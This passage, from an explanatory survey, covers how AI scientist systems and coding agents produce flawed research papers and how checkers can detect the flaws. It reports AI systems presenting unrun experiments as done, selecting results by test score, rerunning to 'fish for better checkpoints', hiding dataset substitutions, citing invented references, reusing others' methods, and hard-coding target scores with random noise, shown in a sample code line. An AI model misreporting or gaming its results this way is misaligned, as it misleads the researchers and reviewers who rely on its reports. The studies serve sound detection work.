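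Two of the three reviewers let the developers publish their reviews, and Yamada and colleagues summarise all three. The reviewers had two main criticisms.

The reviewers wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should help. This flaw is *caught only with expert knowledge*, since a non-expert can see that the paper gives a reason but can't easily tell whether it's a good one. The developers similarly objected that the system treated a lower penalty as proof that the network had become more compositional, without showing that the two are correlated.

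The reviewers also thought the experiments were too narrow to support conclusions about neural networks in general, and the developers agreed that short, artificial expressions weren't enough. A non-expert could see that the conclusion is broader than the experiments if the splitter kept the words "neural networks" in the claim, so this flaw is *caught from the paper alone*. An expert would have to decide which further experiments the paper needs.

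Neither the published reviews nor the summary mentions the overlap, the misplaced penalty, the wrong captions or the citations. One reviewer described the penalty as acting on the hidden state, as the paper does, and suggested testing a design with attention, although the appendix already had a test of attention, with a bar at 100%. The other published review had a confidence rating of 2, which the workshop defines to mean that the reviewer quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

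Mike Cook, an AI researcher at King's College London, told TechCrunch that new workshops often rely on junior reviewers. He also thought it was easier for an AI to write convincingly about a failure. Negative results do make bugs harder to notice. If a method appears to work, reviewers may ask whether the gain is real, but a bad idea and a broken experiment can both lead to no improvement.

### The two rejected papers

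The rejected papers have a more serious fault in common. In both, the system described experiments that it had planned but not carried out.

One paper was about how wrong labels in training data affect a model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches how often it is right. The system wrote that temperature scaling, a standard correction, had brought only limited improvements, but it had written code for temperature scaling and never used it. Yamada and colleagues suspect that the system relied on its plans and code when writing the paper and treated experiments it had never run as completed.

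The invented result is *caught from the paper alone*, because the chart that supposedly supports it compares two networks and has no results for temperature scaling. A checker who searched the code for "temperature" would find an implementation and might wrongly conclude that the experiment had been run. Asking for the output of a run would prevent this mistake. One reviewer noticed that the effect of temperature scaling was unclear, and both published reviews gave the paper a 3.

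The same paper also has plainer errors. The text gives an accuracy of 85% where the chart shows 75%, and a calibration error of up to 0.35 where the chart shows 0.23 or 0.24. Both errors are *caught from the paper alone*. The paper also reports 100 passes through the training data, but the code made only 20 or 30. This error is *caught with artifacts*.

The other rejected paper was about recognising crop pests in photographs. The system claimed to have studied "multi-dataset training", but it had trained a separate model on each of three extra datasets, none of which was about pests. It had tried to train one model on all three, but that code failed, so it used a simpler version that ran. The system also reported that the pest dataset had 25,126 images, but the developers had cut it to a tenth of that to save time. Both flaws are *caught with artifacts*.

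Reviewers gave this paper scores of 3, 7 and 4. The reviewer who gave it a 7 praised its analysis of multi-dataset training, but the one who gave it a 3 couldn't tell what "multi-dataset training" meant, especially as the datasets had different numbers of classes.

### Outside criticism

Outside critics have discussed the significance of the acceptance more than the errors in the paper. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, says that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into a workshop that accepts 70%. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London sees no real novelty in the system's approach. Jeff Clune, one of the developers, calls the papers "okay but not great".

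Clune said a paper costs around $140 and takes up to 15 hours to produce. In the abstract of their workshop talk, *The AI Scientist-v2*, the developers list the time it takes to verify AI outputs among the remaining challenges. Other researchers have since examined the system independently. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how it selects its results, and a later audit scored its papers alongside those of four other systems.

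## Controlled tests for hidden data handling and selective reporting

In September 2025 Luo and colleagues published experiments designed to detect four faults in AI scientist systems: choosing easy benchmarks (shared datasets for comparing methods), letting test data into training, reporting only the most flattering measure of success, and using test scores to decide which result to report.

They tested The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, which the chip company AMD developed with Johns Hopkins University. The language models inside both are now old, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the way a system selects its results is partly built into its software, and researchers have since found similar selection in newer agents.

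### The invented task

Existing datasets would have made the results harder to interpret. A language model has probably been trained on text about them, so a high score could come from memory. A system might also pick a well-known dataset because it is popular rather than because it is easy.

Luo and colleagues invented a task called symbolic pattern reasoning. Each example is a row of symbols, each with a shape and a colour. A hidden rule combines several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles" and "the fourth symbol is red". The right answer is "accept" if the row meets all of them and "reject" otherwise. Because Luo and colleagues wrote the rules and generated the data, they knew how hard each dataset was and how well an honest method could do.

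### Easier benchmarks

To test benchmark choice, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names and shuffled the list for every run. The system had to pick four. Next to each name, they put a made-up "best earlier score", which was higher for easier datasets. In a control condition, they left these scores out.

Without the scores, The AI Scientist-v2 chose about evenly from the five levels of difficulty, with 18% of its choices coming from the easiest level. With the scores, that share rose to 47%. These figures come from the system's written plans, because Luo and colleagues didn't have it run the experiments. About two thirds of the plans named no benchmark. Agent Laboratory did not select by difficulty. It took the first four datasets on the list about 80% of the time, with or without the scores.

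The system was instructed to justify its choice of datasets, so a paper that followed the instructions would contain a claim to check. Suppose the system wrote that its four datasets covered a range of difficulty. A checker with the original list could see that all four had high earlier scores, so the flaw would be *caught with artifacts*. But AI scientist systems don't usually start from a list of 20 candidates. Without such a list, the checker would need to know which harder datasets people in the field use, and the flaw would be *caught only with expert knowledge*.

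### Undisclosed changes of dataset

To find out whether the systems trained on test data, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped a random 20% or 30% of the test labels between "accept" and "reject". A method that had learned the rule perfectly would be marked wrong on every flipped label and score 80% or 70%. It could score much higher only if it had access to the flipped labels, because no rule predicts them. In one run that did not train on test data and had clean training labels, Agent Laboratory's method scored 99.6% on the training data and 79.8% on the test set.

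Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had peeked at the test data. Their result doesn't rule out a small leak, because a method that scores 60% without leaked answers could score 70% with them, which is still well below 80%.

In two of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs and five of The AI Scientist-v2's 20, the system used only part of the supplied dataset or generated a new one. In one case, the logged reason was faster training or prototyping. Agent Laboratory didn't disclose the change in either of its papers, and The AI Scientist-v2 sometimes didn't disclose it either.

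| System | Highest honest score | Reported test accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 70% | 66.0% | −4.0 |
| Agent Laboratory | 70% | 71.0% | +1.0 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 80% | 80.3% | +0.3 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 80% | 100% | +20.0 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 80% | 100% | +20.0 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 70% | 97.5% | +27.5 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 70% | 100% | +30.0 |

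None of the other 33 runs exceeded its ceiling. A checker who compared each score with its ceiling could flag six of these seven runs with no false alarms. Four of the six are beyond doubt. The 80.3% score could be luck, since chance can move a score by about 0.4 points on a test set of 10,000 examples. The comparison would miss the run that scored 66%, which used invented data.

An impossible accuracy is *caught from the paper alone* if someone tells the checker the ceiling. Otherwise the checker would probably miss it, because Luo and colleagues had given the systems the ceiling as the best earlier score, and a paper that reported 100% against 80% would appear to describe a large improvement. In ordinary research, nobody plants errors in the labels, and there is often no known ceiling.

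The code is more generally useful. "We evaluate on the supplied benchmark" is a method claim, and a non-expert can check it by finding the lines that load the data and seeing whether they read the supplied files or generate new rows of symbols. Use of only part of the dataset is slightly harder to notice because the code does open the right files, so the checker would have to compare the number of test examples in the log with the number in the dataset. Both kinds of substitution are *caught with artifacts*.

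Later audits suggest that these faults vary a lot between systems. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 96 code repositories from another automated research system, AutoSOTA. It found leakage in seven repositories but no invented datasets, a category that includes silently using only a small part of the data. Its definition of leakage is broader, however, and includes using the test set to choose a random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of a run). *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published judgments on papers by nine research agents and found that the criterion for test-set leakage almost never applied.

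### The order of the metrics

Luo and colleagues also invented two equally reasonable measures of success. Shape-weighted accuracy gives more credit for a correct answer when the row contains more distinct shapes, and colour-weighted accuracy does the same for colours. They flipped 30% of the test labels, either among rows with all four shapes or among rows with all four colours. The first change mostly lowers the shape-weighted score, and the second the colour-weighted score. A system that reported selectively would favour whichever score fell less.

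Which measures Agent Laboratory reported depended on which one the task description listed first. When shape-weighted accuracy came first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the less favourable result. When colour-weighted accuracy came first, the system reported both measures in 17 of 20 runs.

The AI Scientist-v2 reported both metrics in 22 of 40 runs. In 16 runs it reported neither and used something else, such as the training loss or a metric of its own. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but also no good reason for the choices.

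If a paper reports one measure correctly and leaves out the other, a claim-by-claim review would miss the flaw because the omission doesn't appear in any claim. If asked, a non-expert could easily compare the results table with the task description, which names both measures.

### Choosing the result by its test score

*The AI Scientist-v2* describes a system in which a language model chooses which version of an experiment to develop or report based on performance scores, how training went and the quality of the plots. Agent Laboratory gives each finished run a score between 0 and 1 and builds on the highest-scoring one. In both systems, test scores can inform the choice, so post-hoc selection can happen without any intention to mislead.

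This kind of selection inflates the reported result even if every measurement is correct. Suppose a system tries five methods, each with a true accuracy of 80%. On a test set of 1,000 examples, chance typically moves each score up or down by about 1.3 points, and the best of the five will score about 81.5% on average. With 10,000 examples, it will score about 80.5%. These figures assume that the methods' errors are independent, and the inflation is smaller if they make the same mistakes. The inflation grows with the number of attempts, and AI scientist systems can make many attempts cheaply.

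To measure how much test scores influenced the system's selection, Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects. Within each project, the candidates ranked in the same order on the training data, the validation data (used for tuning) and the test set. The system's selection step picked one candidate per project. Luo and colleagues then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and ran the selection again with everything else unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same candidate both times.

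They repeated this ten times per project, which gave 200 choices in each condition.

| Candidate chosen | Original scores | Inverted test scores |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2: best in training | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist-v2: worst in training | 0% | 49% |
| Agent Laboratory: best in training | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst in training | 1% | 10% |

The AI Scientist-v2 never picked the candidate that was worst in training until that candidate had the best test score, and then it picked it in 98 of 200 choices. Test scores also affected Agent Laboratory's choices, but less strongly. The statistical tests treat the 200 choices as independent, although they are repeats on only 20 projects, which overstates the certainty of the result. Still, the increase for The AI Scientist-v2 is far too large to be luck. The experiment doesn't measure how much selection inflates the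 scores in finished papers, because real candidates rarely do badly in training and then best on the test set.

As with PairBlend, the paper leaves out the other runs, but every sentence in it can still be true, so a claim-by-claim review would miss the omission. A test score well above the training score might make a checker suspicious, but The AI Scientist-v2 reported no training or validation accuracy in any of the 20 runs with flipped labels.

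The flaw would instead be *caught with artifacts* if the system described how it made the choice. Statements such as "We selected the model on validation data" or "we used the test set once" would be false, and a non-expert could disprove the second by counting the test scores in the logs.

Experts also can't see the runs that a paper leaves out. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents opposing opinions on questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 analyses of the same data and reported one, whose result tended to agree with the opinion the agent had been given. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields then read summaries of 40 of these analyses, about as detailed as a typical publication. In 31 cases, at least two of the three reviewers found no major error. They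 may well have been right, since an analysis can be defensible on its own and still be unusual among the 100.

### Selection by newer agents

More capable models still do this. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better training method. When they struggled to make progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

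The reruns appear only in passing in Fable 5's write-up, and only for some of the measures. Sol's write-up leaves them out. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", which is why a claim-by-claim review would have trouble faulting them. A non-expert who read Fable 5's remark about fishing would understand that something was wrong, but the remark is in the transcript, which a checker who is only matching a score to a result file has no reason to read.

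In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) measured selection in data analysis by giving four coding agents simulated data with no true effects and asking for a compelling finding. The agents reported statistically significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with the about 5% expected by chance if they had fixed their analyses in advance. The request invited some searching, so the rates would probably be lower with a neutral prompt.

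The agents were also inconsistent. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 settled on the same analysis every time, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely as usual to choose an analysis to report when its results were favourable. In another test, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still selected heavily among its results. An agent's statement that it didn't select its results is therefore poor evidence that it didn't.

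Gunsilius and colleagues detect selection by resetting the agent and running it again on random parts of the data. If it chooses the same analysis more often when the result looks good, the results are influencing the choice. This works even when the paper doesn't disclose the selection. A non-expert could perhaps start the reruns with ready-made software, but would need the original agent, its instructions and the files it left behind.

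*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that a review of the logs and code behind two agent-written papers found no hidden or misrepresented experiments.

### Checking with and without logs and code

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect each of the four faults. They assembled 200 projects for each fault, half of which had the fault. They gave the model only the paper in one condition, and the paper, logs and code in the other.

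| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Detection rate, with logs and code | False alarm rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51% | 74% | 78% | 30% |

The model performed close to chance (50%) when it had only the papers. With the logs and code, it did much better but still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

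Luo and colleagues had to plant the data leakage and metric misuse by hand, because the systems rarely or never committed these faults. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test set, and altered the logs to match. They don't mention changing the papers. If the papers stayed the same, they contained no trace of the leak, and no reader could have done better than chance. The improvement from 45.5% to 80% would then be partly due to how they planted the fault.

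The figures for post-hoc selection may be too low. The prompt for that fault gives the right rules but ends with a question about whether the paper involves data leakage, apparently copied from another prompt.

A 30% false alarm rate is a serious problem when faults are rare. If 10 of 100 papers have a given fault, a checker with these overall rates would correctly flag about eight of them and wrongly flag 27 of the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right.

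The checker did even worse on a different job. Shen and colleagues adapted it to look for mismatches between reports and code in their 96 repositories, using the newer GPT-5.4. It flagged all 28 that had a problem, but its overall accuracy was only 31%, which means it also flagged 66 of the 68 clean ones. Their own software, also using GPT-5.4, lists the claims in a report and then looks for the code behind each one. It caught 23 of the 28 and wrongly flagged 16 clean repositories. This is encouraging for claim-by-claim checking, although Luo and colleagues hadn't designed their checker for that job.

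These scores don't measure how well people would do. Gemini could process long logs at once, whereas a person would have to search them and might give up. But a person can run the code again or ask a colleague about a suspicious line, which Gemini couldn't do in this test. Gemini also had instructions that named one fault and explained how to recognise it. In a claim-by-claim review, the checker gets a sentence from the paper and may never hear of post-hoc selection. A fairer comparison would give non-experts the same instructions and files.

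The poor result from the papers alone probably applies to people too, at least for faults that leave no trace in the text. Some evidence suggests that people do better when they have more than the paper. In a study of 36 papers, Yue and colleagues found that reviewers identified 9.4 issues per paper with the team's software, which checks claims against the literature and runs the code, compared with 5.6 on their own. Reviewers also spent 74% less time when they used the software. But it had already done much of the checking, so the study doesn't show what the reviewers would have found in the raw files.

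Non-experts with the raw files should check which run produced a reported number and whether that run used the method and data that the paper describes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that only checking whether the number appears somewhere in an agent's files accepts 87–95% of the numbers that belong to a different experiment, measure or run. Tracing the number to its run would catch one from the wrong run, but it would miss a score that the system selected after the fact, because that score does come from the run in the paper.

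## AI-written papers that reuse published ideas

An AI scientist system can run a sound experiment, report it correctly and still present somebody else's method as its own. In the recommender-system test, the first AI Scientist called all twelve of its ideas novel, though several were standard techniques. Twelve ideas on one topic aren't enough to show how common the problem is. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked experts to search for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents.

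### Experts who expected copying

Most of the documents came from an agent that Chenglei Si and colleagues built in 2024. It looks up related papers and writes research proposals, with instructions not to copy those papers or build on them. In Si's study, researchers rated the agent's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that this advantage disappeared in a follow-up, once experts had carried out the ideas.

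Gupta and Pruthi suspected that readers miss copying when nobody tells them to look for it. They recruited 13 experts and told them to presume that each document was plagiarised. Twelve of the experts each chose the three of five new proposals closest to their own work and read those. The other 14 documents were examples that the developers of Si's agent and The AI Scientist had published. Experts often spent over an hour on one document.

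The experts scored each document from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (every step of the method matches earlier work). A 4 meant a significant part of the method came from earlier work. The experts found copying or heavy borrowing in 18 of the 50 documents, or 36%. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the source papers' authors whether they agreed, and adjusted the scores based on the replies. That left 12 confirmed cases, or 24%. Only two documents scored a 1.

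### One method under two names

*Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification*, a proposal from Si's agent, closely follows *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and colleagues. Both estimate how far to trust a language model's answer, and both assume that a model that gives very different answers to the same question is probably guessing.

| Step | In the AI-written proposal | In the published paper |
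|---|---|---|
| Get several answers to one question from the model. | Multiple reasoning paths | Sampled responses |
| Compare every pair of answers. | Mutual reinforcement | Pairwise similarity |
| Link the answers in a network, with stronger links between answers that agree. | Resonance graph | Weighted graph |
| Calculate the uncertainty from the shape of the network. | Score from the graph's properties | Score from the graph's properties |

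Text-matching software would find little here, because the two papers share hardly any wording. Someone would have to find the second paper first, but a non-expert with both papers could probably fill in the table, since each row only requires judging whether two passages describe the same operation.

Automated detectors had the same difficulty. Gupta and Pruthi had a language model write 480 proposals, each deliberately copied from one paper. They tried to detect the copying with two language models (with and without a search of Semantic Scholar), the literature-search system OpenScholar, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker. None was accurate enough unless it received the source paper along with the proposal. The detectors mostly failed to find the source, but were much better at comparing two documents.

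### How far to trust the 24%

Fifty documents is a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random, 12 confirmed cases would be compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 37%.

The documents weren't a random selection, either. Before the main study, Gupta read ten of the published examples and gave six of them a 4 or higher. He is one of the 13 experts, and the 24% includes his scores after the source authors' corrections. If all six stayed at 4 or above, they make up half of the confirmed cases, and the rate among the other 40 documents is 15%.

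Several peer reviewers of the study pointed out that experts who expect copying may also see it where there is none. Gupta and Pruthi compare the task to looking for bugs in a program, where someone who assumes there are bugs will find more of them and other people can then confirm that they are real. That is a good defence of the individual cases, because anyone can put the two papers side by side, but a weaker one of the percentage, which depends on how much borrowing counts as "significant". The source authors would like the credit, so they are not neutral judges of this.

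Human researchers reuse ideas too, and the experts didn't read any human-written papers for comparison. When a reviewer objected to this, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model search old conference reviews for complaints about copying. The rate of serious complaints ranged from 0.8% of papers at ACL 2017 to 6.3% at ICLR 2017. This comparison is weak because the conference reviewers weren't told to look for sources, and Gupta and Pruthi themselves argue that experts miss copying under those conditions. A fair test would give the same experts a mixture of human and AI papers without saying which were which.

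Researchers also haven't agreed on how to distinguish reuse from ordinary influence. Byeongjun Park, an AI researcher, found that the method in an AI-written manuscript closely resembled his own, but he didn't think the two were similar enough to call it plagiarism. The AI Scientist's developers have argued that many of the uncited overlaps are omissions of a kind that human authors also make. Northwestern University's *Policing plagiarism of ideas in generative AI assisted research writing* (2026) describes a May 2026 commentary that still discussed possible definitions.

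Expert ratings are an imperfect measure of novelty, since reviewers seem to call a paper novel partly because they think it is good. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) studied ICLR papers whose reviewers agreed that their novelty was very high or very low. The ratings matched the decision to accept or reject in 93.5% of cases for technical novelty and 97% for empirical novelty, though picking papers from the two extremes exaggerates the match. One automated scorer agreed well with the reviewers, but it agreed just as well when Liu and Zhai gave it summaries of the literature related to a random other paper, so it was probably judging quality from the title and abstract.

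### Correct but uncreative papers at Agents4Science

A paper can also add very little without copying anything. Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author but allowed human co-authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three language models reviewed the 253 complete submissions. Human experts also reviewed the 79 highest-scoring ones, and the organisers accepted 48.

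Human reviewers found some of the papers technically correct but lacking creativity. Bianchi and colleagues don't say how many, so this is only an impression. But some human co-authors made similar comments about their AI systems. One complained that the system struggled to come up with experiments "beyond the templates it had been given".

A claim-by-claim review would miss this flaw, because authors don't normally claim that their paper is creative. A non-expert could correctly confirm every number, method and citation in a dull paper. To tell a routine extension from a surprising one, a reviewer has to know what people in the field would have tried anyway.

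The language models could not replace that knowledge. On a scale of 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave the submissions an average score of 2.3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them 4.2. Gemini's review described one paper as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the paper's human reviewer suspected that it reported only the datasets with good results. The models did find some mistakes that are *caught from the paper alone*. One submission gave a measure of fit as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in the table. Another named two different genes as its top result.

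Invented references were common. The organisers' software searched the web for every reference and flagged those it couldn't find. Only about 44% of the submissions had no flagged references. A flag isn't proof, since automated searches also miss real papers, but non-experts are well suited to checking the flagged references, and an invented one is *caught with a literature search*. System designers can also prevent the problem. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an audit of 1,814 references in papers by ScientistTwo, a 2026 Google system that checks its own references. The audit found no invented references.

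### What a non-expert can do with "this is new"

One earlier paper is enough to refute a claim that something is new, but no search can prove the claim. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* says that calling a result new means only that nobody found it in the literature they could reach. A checker could therefore answer "contradicted", with the earlier paper attached, or "can't tell". If a paper goes to an expert whenever a central claim is unsettled, every paper that claims to be new will go to one.

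A splitter can avoid this by rewriting the claim as "these searches found no earlier version", which a checker can confirm. Removing the method's invented name and listing its steps in plain words would help. Gupta and Pruthi's study also suggests asking the checker to find an earlier paper that does the same thing, rather than whether the idea seems new.

Software can do some of the searching. *OpenNovelty* (2026) describes a tool that lists a paper's contributions, retrieves related work and compares each contribution with it. The tool's report quotes the passages behind each verdict, so a non-expert could read them and judge whether they match. The developers ran the tool on more than 500 submissions to ICLR 2026 and published the reports.

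Liu and Zhai tested this tool on 100 papers, half on drug discovery and half on code generation. They gave it a collection of earlier papers to search, in which they had planted an exact copy of the paper being tested, a paraphrase of it, or its individual claims spread across several papers. They also ran the tool on 99 papers without planting anything.

**The same term.** The tool traced every exact copy to the planted paper. Exact copies are easy to catch by simply comparing words, and AutoResearchClaw's novelty check, which works that way, also responded to every one. A person can find them by typing the method's name into a search engine, as with e-fold cross-validation, so the flaw is *caught with a literature search*. The first AI Scientist's check lowered its novelty score in only 70% of cases, although it was given an exact copy of the paper.

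OpenNovelty traced 96–100% of the paraphrases, which presented the same method under another name, while AutoResearchClaw's check responded to 60%. OpenNovelty's result isn't directly comparable with the far lower one Gupta and Pruthi found for their detectors, because the tests were different. Liu and Zhai's collections held only one or two thousand papers on the same task and always included the source, whereas Gupta and Pruthi's detectors had to find it in the whole literature.

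A non-expert would face the harder version of this task. For the proposal about semantic resonance, a search for "language model uncertainty by comparing several answers" would probably turn up the 2023 paper, along with related methods that group the answers by meaning without building a network. A hasty checker could wrongly report one of those methods as the source. Comparing the methods step by step, as in the table above, should prevent most of these false alarms.

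A renamed method is *caught with a literature search* if someone can describe its steps in ordinary words and searching for that description finds the source. Otherwise, it is *caught only with expert knowledge*. Gupta and Pruthi's experts already knew their field's papers, and many still needed an hour.

A list of likely sources would make reused ideas easier to find. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty and named an earlier work. They used a standard measure of similarity in meaning to rank the papers in their collection against the disputed one. The named work typically ranked eighth, and it was among the top 20 or so in more than half of the cases. Adding it to the collection lowered the automated novelty scores in only about a quarter of cases, but a patient non-expert could read the top 20 abstracts and compare the closest few papers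 in detail.

**Contributions spread over several papers.** OpenNovelty correctly traced 76–78% of the papers whose claims Liu and Zhai had scattered. The first AI Scientist's check did no better than chance on scattered claims. AutoResearchClaw's check responded in only 12% of cases, even when the planted claims were copied word for word.

Splitting a paper into claims should help here, because a checker can search for each piece separately. But if one checker finds the first step of a method in a 2019 paper and another finds the second step in a 2022 paper, the combination may still be new. Much respectable research combines known parts, and Liu and Zhai note that putting known claims together into a coherent whole can itself be a contribution. If reviewers marked a paper down for every old part, they would flag nearly everything. Non-experts can collect the sources, but only experts can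 judge whether the combination was worth a paper, so this flaw is *caught only with expert knowledge*.

OpenNovelty gave no false alarms on the 99 papers without planted material, which suggests a false alarm rate below about 3%. But that rate seems to cover only alarms about planted material. In the same papers, the tool flagged 12% of the contributions as anticipated by earlier work. Some of those flags may be correct, since real papers overlap, but the test doesn't measure how many.

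Literature searches outside such small collections have gone much worse. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a benchmark with three million papers on which language models found fewer than a tenth of the hard targets. Searching the full text of papers worked clearly better than searching the open web, but the models also failed to recognise relevant results in papers they could read. In another test, a tool missed an earlier source that wasn't in its database, and a non-expert using the same database would have missed it too.

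A model can also reach the correct verdict without good evidence. In a third benchmark covered there, 18 models judged whether a given earlier paper had anticipated a newer one. They were often right, but the passages they quoted frequently didn't support their reasons, and they did worst on methods. The best current models are newer and may do better. Non-experts who use such a tool should read the quoted passages and ignore its overall verdict. They should reject a match if the quoted passage doesn't describe the same steps, even if the tool's report sounds confident.

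## Invented results in papers by general coding agents

Coding agents, which people mostly use to write and fix software, can also do research when given a topic and a few pages of instructions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, tested three of them: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Moonshot's Kimi Code (K2.5). Each agent wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, from compilers to computer vision, for a total of 117 papers at about $9 each. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the study's failure rates are probably out of date.

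The agents had to keep a separate folder for each experiment, with its code, settings, results and logs. They were also instructed to copy numbers exactly from the result files and not to make any up.

Every paper then went through three reviews. The first was by the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a program that reads only the manuscript. In the second, the three agents reviewed all the papers, including their own, and could open the files but not change them. In the third, two of the human authors reviewed each paper together, with the files and the earlier reviews at hand.

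### A good score from a paper-only reviewer

The Stanford reviewer gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran the same reviewer on 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted and half rejected. These averaged 5.42 when weighted by the conference's acceptance rate. On this measure, Claude Code's papers were level with the average human submission.

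But the score hardly distinguishes good papers from bad ones. The accepted human papers averaged 5.59 and the rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. Human reviewers had scored the same two groups 1.52 points apart. So an average of 5.45 could belong to a group of good papers or bad ones.

The program's written comments were also less favourable than its scores. It doesn't give a verdict, so Zhang and colleagues read every review and labelled it as an acceptance or a rejection. The reviews counted as acceptances for 76% of the accepted human papers, 52% of the rejected human papers, 41% of Claude Code's papers, 13% of Codex's and 5% of Kimi Code's.

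The program gave a score of 6.3, well above the average for accepted human papers, to a Codex paper whose title describes it as a "12-item" pilot. Zhang and colleagues found that the program favoured polished writing and honest-looking negative results. It also gave 5.3 to a Kimi Code paper on privacy that all three reviewers with access to the files scored 0, a score meant for work that is trivial, wrong or fabricated.

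Average scores were lower in the reviews with files, by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. The files may not account for the whole drop, because these reviews used different reviewers with different instructions, and nobody ran the same reviewers without the files for comparison. The reviewers also differed widely in strictness, with Codex giving an average score of 2.9 across all 117 papers and Kimi Code 5.7. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the papers was good enough for a leading conference.

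### Mismatches between papers and files

The human authors found large differences between the agents.

| Share of papers with the fault | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper doesn't match the artifacts | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Invented or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Abandoned plans | 21% | 18% | 33% |

Each agent wrote 39 papers, so Codex's 5% is two papers. The gap between Codex and Kimi Code is still far too large to be luck.

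The first two rows include more than outright invention. A paper counts as a mismatch if its results are false or if it gives a setting that differs from the one in the code. A reference counts as bad if it is invented or if it cites a real paper with the wrong authors or publication details. Both kinds of bad reference are *caught with a literature search*.

In a paper on compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run, Claude Code reported tests on 87 benchmark programs, but the result files supported only 20. Zhang and colleagues note that this mismatch isn't obvious from the manuscript. Almost anyone with the result files could find it by counting, so it is *caught with artifacts*.

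Yet the AI reviewers, who had the same files, gave this paper an average score of 5.3, and only one of the 117 papers scored higher. Their instructions were to reject any paper whose numbers didn't match its files. Some of them either didn't count the benchmarks or didn't follow the instructions. In a claim-by-claim review, one person's only task would be to check the number 87.

### Results from a random number generator

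The clearest case of invention is Kimi Code's paper on DU-VPT, a method for adapting an image classifier to new kinds of pictures while it is in use. The agent wrote target scores into the code as fixed numbers. The program then recorded random values close to those targets as the results of separate runs. No image classifier produced any of them. The results in the paper were almost identical to the targets.

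A hypothetical line of code that invents an accuracy result might look like `accuracy = 0.62 + random.gauss(0, 0.01)`. It starts from 62% and adds a little random variation, so that the runs differ slightly, as real runs would.

The most obvious check, comparing the paper with its result file, could easily miss this. If the program saves its random values to the file and the agent copies them into the paper, the two will agree. Running the program again wouldn't help either, because it would produce similar numbers every time. Zhang and colleagues are right that a number "either matches results.json or it does not", but here a match would not be evidence that the result is real.

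The invention is *caught with artifacts* if the checker opens the program that wrote the results. A non-expert who can follow Python would see that the scores come from a random number generator, without knowing how image classifiers work. The checker could also look at the logs. Real training usually leaves a record of the loss changing over time, and the agents were supposed to note how long each experiment took, so a missing loss record or a benchmark that finishes in two seconds should raise suspicion even in a non-expert.

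Automatic software tests are a weak safeguard against invented results, because a program that outputs made-up accuracy figures can run without errors. Ding and colleagues point out that the tests coding agents run on their own code confirm that it behaves as the test requires, but a researcher needs to know whether the code supports a scientific result.

Kimi Code described two more analyses in the DU-VPT paper that had no code or logs, one of how much the classifier forgets as it adapts and one of how well it recognises the kind of change in the pictures. These are also *caught with artifacts*, although the checker has to infer the problem from missing files. That is reasonable when the folder is complete. The agents had to leave a note for any planned experiment they skipped, so a missing experiment with no note is strong evidence. If only some of the files were released, the right answer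 would be "can't tell".

### A baseline with no run behind it

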